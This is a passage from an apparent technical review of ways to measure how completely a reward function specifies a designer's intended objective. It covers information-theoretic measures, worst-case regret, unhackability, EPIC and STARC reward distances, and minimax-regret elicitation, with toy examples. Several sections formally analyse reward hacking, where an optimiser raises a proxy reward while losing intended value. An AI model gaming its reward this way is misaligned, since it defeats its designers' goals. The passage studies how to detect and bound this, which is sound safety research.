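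Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation is unlikely to solve the designer's problem. They consider deterministic environments and assume that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then no more attainable than any one of its outcomes, so p does not change. The assumption is reasonable for two shelves behind the same locked door, but it fails for desks in different buildings, which are equally good places for a parcel and are never attainable together. Rules such as "don't put parcels in bins" are useful because they apply in places the designer has never seen, and the assumption excludes this kind of generalisation.

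Reward models tend to diverge on unfamiliar data, which supports some of the preprint's pessimism. But the size of the bound in Theorem 2 depends on how people's values group outcomes across environments, and the preprint doesn't measure this for any real task.

### A few bits can help a weak optimiser

Theorem 3 concerns a system that optimises less hard. It starts from a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies and shifts probability towards those with higher specified reward. The probability of policy π is proportional to

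exp(λ × expected R_s under π)

where λ is the optimisation pressure. The theorem states that for any number of bits K > 0, however small, there is a reward with I(R*; R_s) ≤ K and a pressure λ > 0 at which the system does better on average than the uninformed policies. The only further condition is that some of those policies must sometimes be better than others.

In the proof, R_s is a small multiple of R* plus random noise. The smaller the multiple, the fewer bits of information R_s contains about R*. As λ rises from zero, the expected true reward rises, because the noise favours good and bad policies equally on average while the R* term favours good ones. A little search helped the parcel robot in the same way.

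Theorem 3 guarantees that some improvement exists, but not that it is large or that a designer could find the right λ without access to R*. The theorem also implies that no fixed number of bits makes a specification complete enough, since the number required depends on how hard the system optimises.

### All the information and the worst reward

Suppose a designer always writes R_s = −R*. As in the two-author argument, optimising R_s then gives the worst possible result. But anyone who knows about the reversal can recover R* exactly, so the mutual information is as high as it can be. This does not contradict Theorem 1, which shows that many bits are necessary for a safe reward under its assumptions, not that they are sufficient.

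The proof of Theorem 1 shows why mutual information does not distinguish a reward from its reverse. It replaces R_s with E[R*|R_s], the average intended objective given the specification. Under the theorem's assumptions, this replacement carries no more information than R_s and does at least as well on average. For the reversed reward, the replacement is R* itself. Mutual information therefore measures what an ideal interpreter could recover from the specification, whereas an actual system optimises R_s as written. Inverse reward design attempts to build such an interpreter by treating the written reward as evidence about the intended one.

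As with the peanut shopper, a wrong model of the person can mislead the interpreter. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, scored simulated demonstrations by their mutual information with the reward. They stopped using this score when they deliberately gave the learner the wrong model of the demonstrator, because it isn't a valid measure of performance in that case. One experiment had 25 candidate rewards, so the true one started with a probability of 4 percent. After 181 demonstrations, a learner that mistook an improving demonstrator for a fixed one, or the reverse, had barely raised that probability.

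Another weakness is that the number of bits depends on the prior. If the robot considers eight spots equally likely, a reward that names the correct one conveys three bits. If the robot already gives the desk a probability of 93 percent and each other spot 1 percent, naming the correct spot conveys only 0.56 bits on average. Dividing by the entropy H(R*) removes this difference, since both figures become 100 percent, but the percentage for a partial specification can still change with the prior.

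Mutual information also counts bits that make no difference to what the system does. Suppose there are 1,000 spots, each equally likely to be good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0), and the robot can reach only two of them.

- A reward that is correct about the 998 unreachable spots and gives the other two the same score conveys 998 bits. The robot chooses between the two blindly, and its average regret is 0.25.
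- A reward that is correct about one reachable spot and gives all the others a fixed middling score conveys one bit. The robot goes to that spot if it is good and to the other reachable spot if not, so its regret is always zero.

State coverage has the same problem when it counts unreachable states. A designer can give those states zero weight, but mutual information has no weights to adjust.

### Counting only the bits that matter

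One repair comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how far a message can be compressed for a given loss of accuracy. If regret measures the loss, the rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest amount of information about R* that a choice must contain to keep average regret at or below D. For the robot with two reachable spots, the values are:

| Average regret allowed | Bits required |
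|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 0.125 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0 |

Zero regret requires only half a bit on average, because half the time the two reachable spots are equally good or equally bad and either will do. The 998 unreachable spots don't change the number of bits required.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, use this function to let an agent choose what to learn about an unknown environment. An agent that accepts a slightly worse action never needs more bits than an agent that requires the best one, and in a complex environment it may need far fewer. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) likewise defines distortion as a shortfall in performance. Both papers study learning rather than specification, but the same calculation gives a designer the minimum information that a reward must supply. Theorem 1 similarly bounds the information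 needed to keep performance above a threshold.

However, R(D) describes the task, not a particular specification. Scoring a specification by how much information the robot's choice contains about R* would bring back the sign flip. A robot that always picks the bad spot when the two differ would score the same half bit as a robot that always picks the good one, although the first robot has higher regret.

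The other repair is to measure the value of the information instead of its bits. This value is the expected value of the best decision after receiving the information, minus the expected value of the best decision without it. For the same robot, the 998 verdicts on unreachable spots have zero value, while the first verdict on a reachable spot has a value of 0.25.

In the preprint *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply that concept to language-model agents that receive vague requests. The agent asks a question only if the expected improvement in its final action outweighs the burden on the user. They object to information gain because it ignores the stakes. For example, identifying one of 100 animals in one of their tasks takes 6.6 bits if all are equally likely and earns 1 point, while choosing among 15 medical conditions in another takes only 3.9 bits but earns 10 points.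 Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions.

The value of information still depends on a prior and assumes an ideal interpreter. A reversed reward is worth as much as a correct one to an agent that knows about the reversal, but its actual value to an agent that doesn't know can be negative.

### How reward learning uses information gain

Researchers who learn rewards from people have used mutual information for years, mostly to decide what to ask next. A standard method chooses the question whose answer is expected to reveal most about the reward's parameters w:

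I(answer; w) = H(answer) − H(answer|w)

The second term is the uncertainty that would remain about the answer even if w were known, because people sometimes answer inconsistently. Two almost identical runs make a poor question because the person would be guessing no matter what w is. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) explains that the method therefore balances how much a correct answer would reveal against how confidently the person can give one. In a user study in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), each participant answered 15 questions chosen this way and 15 chosen by an older method, volume removal. Participants found the information-gain questions easier and preferred the resulting behaviour.

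Similar methods now apply to written tasks. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) selects clarifying questions by expected information gain. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a preprint, uses information gain about a user's hidden goal as a training reward.

For these purposes the weaknesses of mutual information are less serious, because the learner interprets the answers instead of optimising them literally, and all the candidate questions share one prior. But some of the bits can still be irrelevant. In one of Giles and Chan's experiments, four candidate rewards differed only by shaping, and a practised demonstrator behaved identically under all of them. A demonstrator who was still learning revealed which reward was true, because each reward led to different mistakes during learning. This provides up to two bits of information about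 the reward, but all four candidates call for the same behaviour in that environment.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that collects food without knowing which items a person likes. It can move only four steps, and two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward would ask about all four. The paper's method finds the two plausible policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, then asks the question that reveals most about that difference. Lindner and colleagues decided against measuring information about which policy is best, partly because identifying the best one matters little when the leading policies have similar returns.

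In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) choose questions that make the remaining candidate rewards agree on whatever the designer cares about, such as how they rank runs. One of their measures of agreement is the EPIC distance. Their method did up to 85 percent better than standard information gain at learning rewards that transfer to new settings. In the preprint *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) instead measure information about whether the current policy's action in each state is right, nearly right or wrong. The learner therefore has no reason to find out how much worse one action is than another once it knows which is worse.

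For written instructions, the preprint *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses regret instead of bits. Its benchmark has 43 planning tasks in which an operator knows facts that are missing from the request and the records. The regret for each missing fact is the loss that the safest plan can still incur when the planner doesn't know whether the fact holds. Calculating it requires no prior, because it takes the worse of the two cases. In a task about driving passengers, the best plan changes if vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 but not if vehicle 2 must return by 10:40, so the fact about vehicle 2 scores zero even though the two facts look equally important.

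Four language models rarely distinguished the facts that mattered from similar facts that didn't. They uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the others. Even the best model's first plan had an average loss of 0.60, where 0 is an optimal plan and 1 is an impossible one, compared with 0.03 when it had every fact from the start. Only 9 percent of the hidden facts changed the objective, so these results are mainly about incomplete task descriptions.

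The benchmark also shows that a fact's value depends on which other facts the planner has. Vehicle 1's deadline has a regret of 0.353 for a planner with only the records, but 0.007 for one with all the other facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of zero for the first planner and 0.141 for the second. A designer therefore cannot score an incomplete instruction by valuing each missing clause separately and adding up the values.

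## What does worst-case regret under the intended objective say about completeness?

Under worst-case regret, a specification is complete to within ε if optimising it loses at most ε, as measured by the intended objective R*. However, "optimising" can mean several things, and the same reward can have zero regret under one meaning and maximum regret under another.

### Four kinds of worst case

J_s and J* are again the expected returns under R_s and R*. The simplest version assumes that the system finds an optimal policy π_s for the specified reward:

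Regret at the optimum = max over π of J*(π) − J*(π_s)

If several policies tie for best under R_s, the result depends on which one the system finds. A cautious designer assumes the worst of them:

Regret over ties = max over π of J*(π) − min over optimal π_s of J*(π_s)

Training often stops before it reaches an optimum. Another version therefore covers every change from one policy, π₁, to another, π₂, that does not lower the specified return:

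Regret over changes = max of J*(π₁) − J*(π₂), over all pairs with J_s(π₂) ≥ J_s(π₁)

Each version is at least as large as the one before it, because the allowed changes include moving from the best policy under R* to any optimal policy for R_s. A designer who does not know where the system will run can also take the largest value of any of the three across a set of possible environments.

The table applies these to the toy boat race, where R* gives 10 for finishing by either channel and 0 for circling. The brackets show the specified returns for going north, going south and circling. The last column gives the regret over ties in the worse of two environments, the original and one with the north channel blocked.

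| Specified reward | At the optimum | Over ties | Over changes | Worse of two environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finishing, north preferred (10, 9, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| North channel only (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Nothing (0, 0, 0) | 0 or 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Points for targets (5, 5, 6) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A boat that fully optimises the north-only reward finishes the race and loses no intended value. But a boat that circles 99 percent of the time and otherwise goes north has a specified return of 0.01. This is higher than the zero for always going south, but the boat's intended value is 9.9 lower. An optimiser that starts from the southern route could pass through such a policy.

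Doubling R* doubles every regret without changing what the author wants, so comparing regret across tasks requires a common scale. *STARC* divides regret by the range of the intended objective, max J* − min J*, which puts it between 0 and 1. (If all policies tie under R*, both the range and the regret are zero.) But the range depends on the worst available policy, even if no system would ever adopt it. If the boat could also go over a waterfall, worth −990, the range would grow from 10 to 1,000 and the normalised regret from circling would shrink from 1 to 0.01, so it makes sense to report the raw regret as well.

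### When the loss has to be zero

The strictest standard allows no loss at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J_s(π′) > J_s(π) and J*(π′) < J*(π)

and unhackable otherwise. A tie under R_s does not count as a disagreement, so unhackability is slightly weaker than zero regret over changes.

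In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is worth 1 to the owner and the robot's policies are the eight possible sets of rooms, a reward that includes only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A reward that includes only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Including all three rooms gives 100 percent feature coverage but does not guarantee that the reward is unhackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the same reward is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, which is worth more than both combined.

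Even the reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom becomes hackable once the robot can choose at random what to clean. A robot that cleans only the kitchen has a specified return of 0 and an intended value of 1. A robot that tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads gets 0.5 on both, so switching from the first policy to the second raises the specified return but lowers the intended value.

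This happens because expected return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If those frequencies are the coordinates of a point, all points with the same specified return lie on a flat surface, as do all points with the same intended value. When the two families of surfaces are not parallel, some direction raises J_s and lowers J*, and a small step that way gives a pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order. The rewards avoid such disagreement only when both increase in the same direction, so that they rank all policies identically, or when one of them is constant.

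Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds for any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning one with room for a small step in every direction. Such sets include the set of all policies, the set of policies whose return is within any fixed positive distance of the optimum, and the set of policies that are almost but not entirely deterministic. The designer therefore can't avoid the problem by assuming that the system will learn well or explore little.

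For any reward and almost any finite set of policies, however, some other reward ranks the policies differently without being constant or hackable. Gradually changing the original reward towards one that reverses the order of some pair produces such a reward, because the pair must tie before its order reverses, and ties are allowed. The preprint *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in this theorem, which fails when the visit frequencies of all the policies lie on a single line. A reward can then rank the policies only in one order, in the reverse order or all equal, so the pair cannot tie unless all the policies do. The finite case covers the set of all deterministic policies, but most training methods adjust action probabilities gradually, so it rarely describes what a learner can do.

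Unhackability is therefore of little use as a yes-or-no test of completeness. It rejects both the boat reward that slightly prefers the north channel, whose regret is at most 1, and the one that gives points for targets, whose regret can reach 10. It accepts the reward that is always zero, because a constant reward never reverses the ranking of two policies. It also rejects almost any reward for a narrow task if R* includes everything the designer values. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They suggest ignoring disagreements in which the intended value falls by less than some ε, which brings back a graded measure.

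### Which differences between rewards matter

Measuring regret directly takes a lot of computation, and a poor result may come from the training rather than the reward. A reward distance avoids both problems by comparing R_s with R* as functions. The most obvious distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, can be badly misleading. In the boat race, R* has values (10, 10, 0). The reward that gives points for targets, (5, 5, 6), is 9.3 away from it, while the faithful reward for finishing, (1, 1, 0), is 12.7 away. Multiplying a reward by a large positive constant moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies, and a reward with tiny values is close to its negative even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

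A useful distance should ignore changes that leave the ranking alone. There are exactly three kinds in a fixed environment, according to a result of Skalse and Abate (2023) on which *STARC* builds:

- multiplying the reward by a positive constant
- adding potential-based shaping
- moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing its average, as when a reward of 1 for either of two equally likely states becomes 100 for one and −98 for the other.

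The paper calls the last of these S′-redistribution. Two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of these changes turns one into the other.

### EPIC and its blind spots

EPIC, as mentioned earlier, correlates two rewards after removing any shaping. To remove it, Gleave and colleagues replace each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

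where A, S and S′ are an action and two states drawn independently at random from chosen distributions. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds the discounted average for leaving s′. Suppose a shaping potential makes leaving s cheaper or dearer by some amount. The average over actions from s changes by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels it. The term for s′ cancels the bonus for arriving there in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

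Computing an EPIC distance doesn't require the environment's transition probabilities, so one distance can bound the regret at the optimum in untried environments, provided the coverage distribution includes the transitions that matter there. In one of Gleave and colleagues' examples, two rewards on a small grid lead to the same behaviour if the agent always moves where it intends to. If it sometimes slips, only one of the rewards makes a detour around a cliff worthwhile. Watching trained agents on the no-slip grid would suggest that the rewards were equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

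In a simulated maze, a reward learned from labels and one learned from comparisons had EPIC distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward, estimated on randomly chosen actions. Agents trained on them got returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78 and led to returns of about −27 and −31. Gleave and colleagues also built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Its distance was only 0.017 on random actions, but an agent trained on it got −30.4. The distance rose to 0.40 on a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which reaches more of the maze.

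Even with better sampling, EPIC does not remove the third kind of harmless change, and *STARC* proves that EPIC therefore cannot bound normalised regret. For example, suppose that R* gives 1 for finishing and R_s gives −1. Both also add a term to the reward for some action, which is 1,000 or −1,000 with equal probability depending on the next state. This term averages zero, so it does not affect how either reward ranks policies, and the two rewards rank them in opposite orders. But the term dominates the correlation between the rewards, so the EPIC distance is close to zero while the normalised regret is 1.

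The opposite error also occurs. Suppose that one reward function rewards only one action, giving 1 if it leads to state A and 0.1 if it leads to state B, while a second function swaps these amounts. In every possible environment, both functions rank policies by how often they take that action, yet the EPIC distance between the functions is positive.

Wulfe and colleagues proposed a variant called DARD in 2022, which averages using the environment's actual transition probabilities. *STARC* criticises DARD because the paper that introduced it contains no proof of a regret bound, and because rewards for impossible transitions can still affect the distance. Two rewards that agree on every possible transition may therefore have a nonzero distance between them.

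### How STARC works

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between rewards. Each one canonicalises two rewards, normalises them and measures how far apart the results are.

1. Canonicalising removes shaping and redistribution together. One way to do this, which the paper calls VAL, takes any fixed policy π, such as choosing actions at random, and replaces R(s, a, s′) with the average over next states S′ of R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s). Here V(s) is the return that π expects from state s. The new number is how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start.
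2. Normalising divides the result by its size, so that scale no longer matters. A reward that ties all policies becomes zero everywhere at the first step and stays there.
3. Any ordinary distance, such as the square root of summed squares, then compares the two results.

In the boat race, if π chooses among the three options at random, canonicalising turns R* from (10, 10, 0) into (3.33, 3.33, −6.67), and normalising then gives (0.41, 0.41, −0.82). The same steps turn the points for targets into (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82), the exact negative.

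| Specified reward | Plain distance from R* | STARC distance from R* | Normalised regret over changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing (1, 1, 0) | 12.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Finishing, north preferred (10, 9, 0) | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| North channel only (1, 0, 0) | 13.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing (0, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Points for targets (5, 5, 6) | 9.3 | 2 | 1 |

The main theorems of *STARC* state that, for any distance d in the family and any finite environment, there are positive constants L and U such that

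L × d(R*, R_s) ≤ (regret over changes) / (max J* − min J*) ≤ U × d(R*, R_s)

whenever R* does not tie all policies. The constants depend on the environment and the choice of distance, but not on the two rewards. The upper bound means that a small distance is enough to guarantee a small loss. The lower bound means that it is also necessary: if the distance is large, some change that does not lower the specified return costs a lot.

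As in the picture of unhackability, each reward defines a direction in the space of visit frequencies. A STARC distance is, up to constants, the angle between the two rewards' directions. The wider the angle, the more intended value a policy can lose without losing specified return. The cosine in models of employee pay works similarly, but it depends on how someone divides the work into tasks, whereas STARC takes its coordinates from the environment's states and actions.

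*STARC* calls a distance metric "sound" if it has the upper bound and "complete" if it has the lower one. Here "complete" describes the metric, not the specification, so a complete metric can rate a specification as terrible, as it does for the points for targets.

The paper also proves that any two distances with both bounds are equal up to constant factors, and concludes that we should not expect to improve on the family substantially. This strong result applies to one definition of regret, and the paper suggests that a weaker definition might allow more permissive distances. The constant factors can also matter a great deal in practice. Two distances in the family can rank the same pair of specifications in opposite orders, and converting a distance of 0.1 into a maximum loss requires a value of U for the environment in question. In the table, the points-for-targets reward is twice as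 far from R* as the north-only reward, although both have the same normalised regret.

### How well the distances predict regret

To test the distances, *STARC* generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and computed how strongly each of 223 candidate measures correlated with regret.

| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0.304 |
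| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL, summed squares | 0.856 |
| STARC with VAL, summed absolute values | 0.873 |

The measure with the highest correlation, 0.876, was not a STARC distance, because its first step removes shaping but not redistribution. Its final step weights transitions by their probability, which may have much the same effect as removing redistribution. Among the normalised distances built on VAL, correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, even though the theorems give them all the same kind of guarantee. That range gives some indication of how much the constants in the guarantees matter.

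These figures do not test the worst case. The experiment measured regret only at the optimum, averaged over using each reward's best policy under the other reward, so it left out most of the changes that the bounds cover. The pairs are also less varied than their number suggests, because they come from 192 environments with 16 starting pairs each, and the researchers filled in the rest by moving from one reward to the other in 16 steps. Random numbers may also differ from designers' mistakes, which tend to be things like forgetting a vase or choosing a bad stand-in for commute time.

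In larger environments, researchers have to estimate the distances from samples. *STARC* reports a test on Reacher, a simulated robot arm that moves its tip to a target. The estimated distances from the true reward were 0.90 for a version that differed only by shaping, 1.26 for one with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward reversed. The order is as expected, but the first distance should have been 0 and the last 2, so the estimates covered less than half the full range. The paper attributes the error in the first distance to noise, which always adds to the total because the estimate sums absolute values. A designer could use these estimates to choose between two specifications, but not to decide that one of them was good enough.

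### Access to the intended objective

All of these quantities need R*, for the reasons that apply to any measure of faithfulness, so their natural home is a benchmark whose builders wrote the true reward themselves. Gleave and colleagues point out that a benchmark can economise on an expensive R*. If a cheaper reward R_P is within ε of it, then

distance(R_s, R*) ≤ distance(R_s, R_P) + ε

so comparing each new specification with R_P is enough. Someone still has to establish ε, though, and that requires R*.

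Without a true reward, they suggest comparing learned rewards with one another and trusting large clusters more, since several methods arrived at similar answers. That is reasonable if the methods fail independently. But reward models trained from the same language model can share its biases, and models that do would also form a cluster. A designer who doesn't know R* but can list the candidates for it can take the maximum regret over the list.

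### Weak optimisers

Regret over changes can be very pessimistic. Suppose R* covers everything a person values and R_s rewards washing dishes. Skalse and colleagues note that a policy might score low on dishes but solve climate change. Switching from that policy to washing dishes counts as an enormous loss, even though no robot learning to wash dishes would start from a policy that solves climate change. They propose weighting disagreements by how likely training is to encounter the policies involved. Nobody can calculate those probabilities in general, but a designer could restrict the maximum to policies within a system's reach, much as one can report state coverage at several levels of capability.

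Another option is to change the standard of comparison. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the specified reward to correlate with the true one on what that policy does. Reward hacking then means that optimising R_s leaves the system worse off than the base policy:

J*(π_s) < J*(π_base)

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which adopts this definition, describes it as less strict than unhackability. The definition suits a designer who wants to know whether further training will do harm, but it can pass an incomplete specification. If the base policy finishes one boat race in ten and the optimised policy finishes two in ten, no hacking has occurred by this definition, but the regret is still 8 out of 10.

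Weak optimisation is not always safer, either. The north-only reward leads to zero regret at its optimum, but regret can reach 9.9 before optimisation gets to that point. A designer who reports only the regret at the optimum, assuming that a weaker system will do less damage, can therefore be wrong.

### Changing environments

Gleave and colleagues give an extreme example of how regret depends on the environment. In their example, the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does. Every policy then has the same value, so regret is zero for any reward. This means no distance that ignores the environment can have a lower bound like STARC's.

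Taking the maximum over all possible environments errs in the opposite direction, by exaggerating small flaws. Suppose the boat reward that slightly prefers north is used in an environment with only two options: going south for certain, or a gamble with a 95 percent chance of north and a 5 percent chance of circling. The specified returns are 9 and 9.5, so the boat takes the gamble. It loses only 0.5, but that is the entire range of R* in this environment, so the normalised regret is 1. Such an environment can be built whenever R_s and R* rank two gambles in opposite orders. A worst case over environments is informative only if the designer limits the set to plausible ones or measures the loss in absolute units.

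Errors in the designer's model of the environment add to the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies a single reward evaluated under two sets of transition probabilities that differ by at most δ for any state and action (in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two models cannot rank two policies in opposite orders with a gap in return of more than roughly δ/(1 − γ)² in both models. With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this approximation gives 10, and the exact bound, which the preprint proves is tight, is about 9. The highest possible return is 100. A simulator that is accurate to a tenth of a percent at each step can therefore still mislead the designer about which policies lose value over a long run.

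### Omissions and wrong weights

Regret does not distinguish a missing feature from a badly weighted one. This is an advantage when predicting harm, as with the traffic reward that gave almost no weight to acceleration. But it makes regret less useful for repairing a specification, because the designer needs to know whether to add a term or adjust one.

A designer with access to R* can split the regret into two parts. The smallest regret that any weighting of the named features achieves is due to omission, and the rest is due to the weights. In the version of the recommender whose features cannot fall below zero, the best possible utility is 20. Naming three of the four features with weights of 10, 1 and 1 led to a utility of 11.9, while equal weights on the same three features led to 17.3. Of the total regret of 8.1, omission accounts for 2.7 and wrong weights for 5.4. Correcting the weights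 would recover twice as much utility as then adding the missing feature. A designer guided by feature coverage, which was 75 percent, would have looked to the missing feature first.

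## Can worst-case regret be bounded when the intended objective is only partly known?

A designer who can't specify the intended objective, R*, can often narrow it down. For example, they may know that speed and care both matter but not how much care is worth. The reward functions that remain possible form a candidate set. If R* is in the set, the largest regret over the set is an upper bound on the actual regret, and computing it doesn't require knowing which candidate is right.

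### From one objective to a set

Write Regret(π, R) for the regret of policy π if candidate R is the intended objective. Then

Maximum regret(π) = max over all candidates R of Regret(π, R)

Minimax regret = min over π of Maximum regret(π)

Minimax regret is the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can guarantee across a set of candidate rewards. It measures how complete a specification is when the specification is the whole set and the system plans with every candidate in mind instead of optimising one literally.

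Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast, which is worth 3, or carefully, which is worth 2.4 + w. The designer knows only that w is between 0 and 10.

| Choice | Value if w = 0 | Value if w = 10 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 | 3 | 9.4 |
| Careful | 2.4 | 12.4 | 0.6 |

Driving carefully limits the regret to 0.6. (Choosing at random to drive fast 6 percent of the time would lower the limit slightly, to 0.564.) If the designer then says that w is above 0.6, careful driving is best for every remaining value and its maximum regret is zero. The specification is now complete for this decision, although w could still be anything from 0.6 to 10. If all values of w are equally likely at the start, asking whether w exceeds 0.6 yields only about a third of a bit of information on average, but either answer determines which way of driving is best.

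The specification is complete only for these two options. If the robot later gains a gentler option worth 2w, careful driving could have a regret of 7.6.

The candidates must also share a scale, which the fixed value of 3 provides here. If the designer had only ranked the options, the set would contain every positive multiple of each candidate, and any policy's maximum regret would be zero or infinite.

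Maximin, a more common rule for planning under uncertainty, picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. It would choose fast driving, which guarantees 3 instead of 2.4. That choice risks losing 9.4 to avoid a possible loss of 0.6.

### Asking only the questions that matter

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2009, used minimax regret to choose which questions to put to a designer. The designer starts with a lower and an upper bound on the reward for each action in each state. A policy's regret is always highest at a corner of this set, where every reward is at one of its bounds. With 50 unknown rewards there are more than 10¹⁵ corners, too many to check, so the method builds up a short list:

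1. Find the policy with the lowest maximum regret against the candidates on the list.
2. Search the whole set for the candidate under which this policy has the most regret.
3. If that regret is no higher than the figure from step 1, stop. Otherwise add the candidate to the list and repeat.

Step 1 is an ordinary linear program. Step 2 is much slower because the best alternative policy changes with the candidate. Maximin needs a policy's lowest value over the set, which is easier to find. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning with uncertain models, notes that efficient algorithms exist when linear constraints define the set.

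Each question is whether one reward is at least b, the midpoint of its current interval. The simplest strategy is to ask about the widest interval. Regan and Boutilier's better strategy is to multiply each interval's width by how often the current policy, or the rival policy from step 2, takes that action in that state, and ask about the interval with the largest product. Questions about rewards that neither policy collects would not reduce minimax regret. In the delivery example, if the true w is 1, the midpoints are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625, and the fourth answer settles the decision.

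Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, using a hidden true reward to generate the answers. Minimax regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, although the intervals still had 67.8 percent of their original total width. Asking about the widest interval instead reduced the total width to 15.6 percent but lowered regret more slowly. Remaining uncertainty about the reward was therefore a poor guide to remaining regret. The faster strategy found a near-optimal policy within 50 questions and needed the rest to prove the policy was near-optimal.

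In a second test, the task was to divide computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Minimax regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12 percent of the combinations. This test used a faster approximation of step 2 that can underestimate regret, so the figure isn't a guaranteed bound. But the true regret, which the experimenters could calculate because they had written the reward, also fell almost to zero.

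These results assume that every answer is correct. A wrong answer can remove R* from the set, and the measured regret is then no longer an upper limit.

### When the environment is also uncertain

In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) consider a finite list of possible environments that may differ in rewards, transitions or both. They prove that finding the deterministic policy with the lowest maximum regret is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. However, their proof relies on differences in transitions. If only the rewards differ and the policy can randomise, the linear program in step 1 is enough.

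They also studied designers who will learn the true environment just before deployment but can prepare only a few policies. Preparing two policies instead of one eliminated the regret in two of their six benchmarks and substantially reduced it in the others. In the delivery example, two policies are enough for every value of w.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measure worst-case regret across environments when the objective is known. In their example, a mouse is rewarded for finding cheese that is nearly always in the corner of a maze during training. They prove that if the exceptions are rare enough, a policy that always goes to the corner can count as approximately optimal under ordinary training. But a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum loses at most ε on average under any mix of the mazes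 considered. The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare mazes. They acknowledge that designers may get the reward wrong in exactly those mazes, and the method does not protect against that.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A candidate set can also come from the specified reward itself. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer writes as evidence about R* in the environment the designer had in mind. They assume that designers are more likely to write rewards that work well there:

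P(R_s | R*) ∝ exp(β × expected true return from optimising R_s in the training environment)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Combining this formula with a prior over R* gives a probability for each candidate R*.

Inverse Reward Design gives the example of a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. Because the training environment has no lava, a reward that penalises lava produces the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The written reward is therefore no evidence of how the designer values lava, and candidate rewards that penalise it heavily remain plausible.

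The robot then draws a sample of candidates and picks the route whose lowest value across the sample is highest. This rule is maximin rather than minimax regret, and its result depends on the reference point for measuring value. In the delivery example, if fast driving counts as zero, careful driving could be worth as little as −0.6, so the robot drives fast. If careful driving counts as zero, fast driving could be worth as little as −9.4, so the robot drives carefully. Minimax regret doesn't depend on the reference point, because adding the same amount to every option under a candidate leaves the differences between options unchanged. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results with the average features from training.

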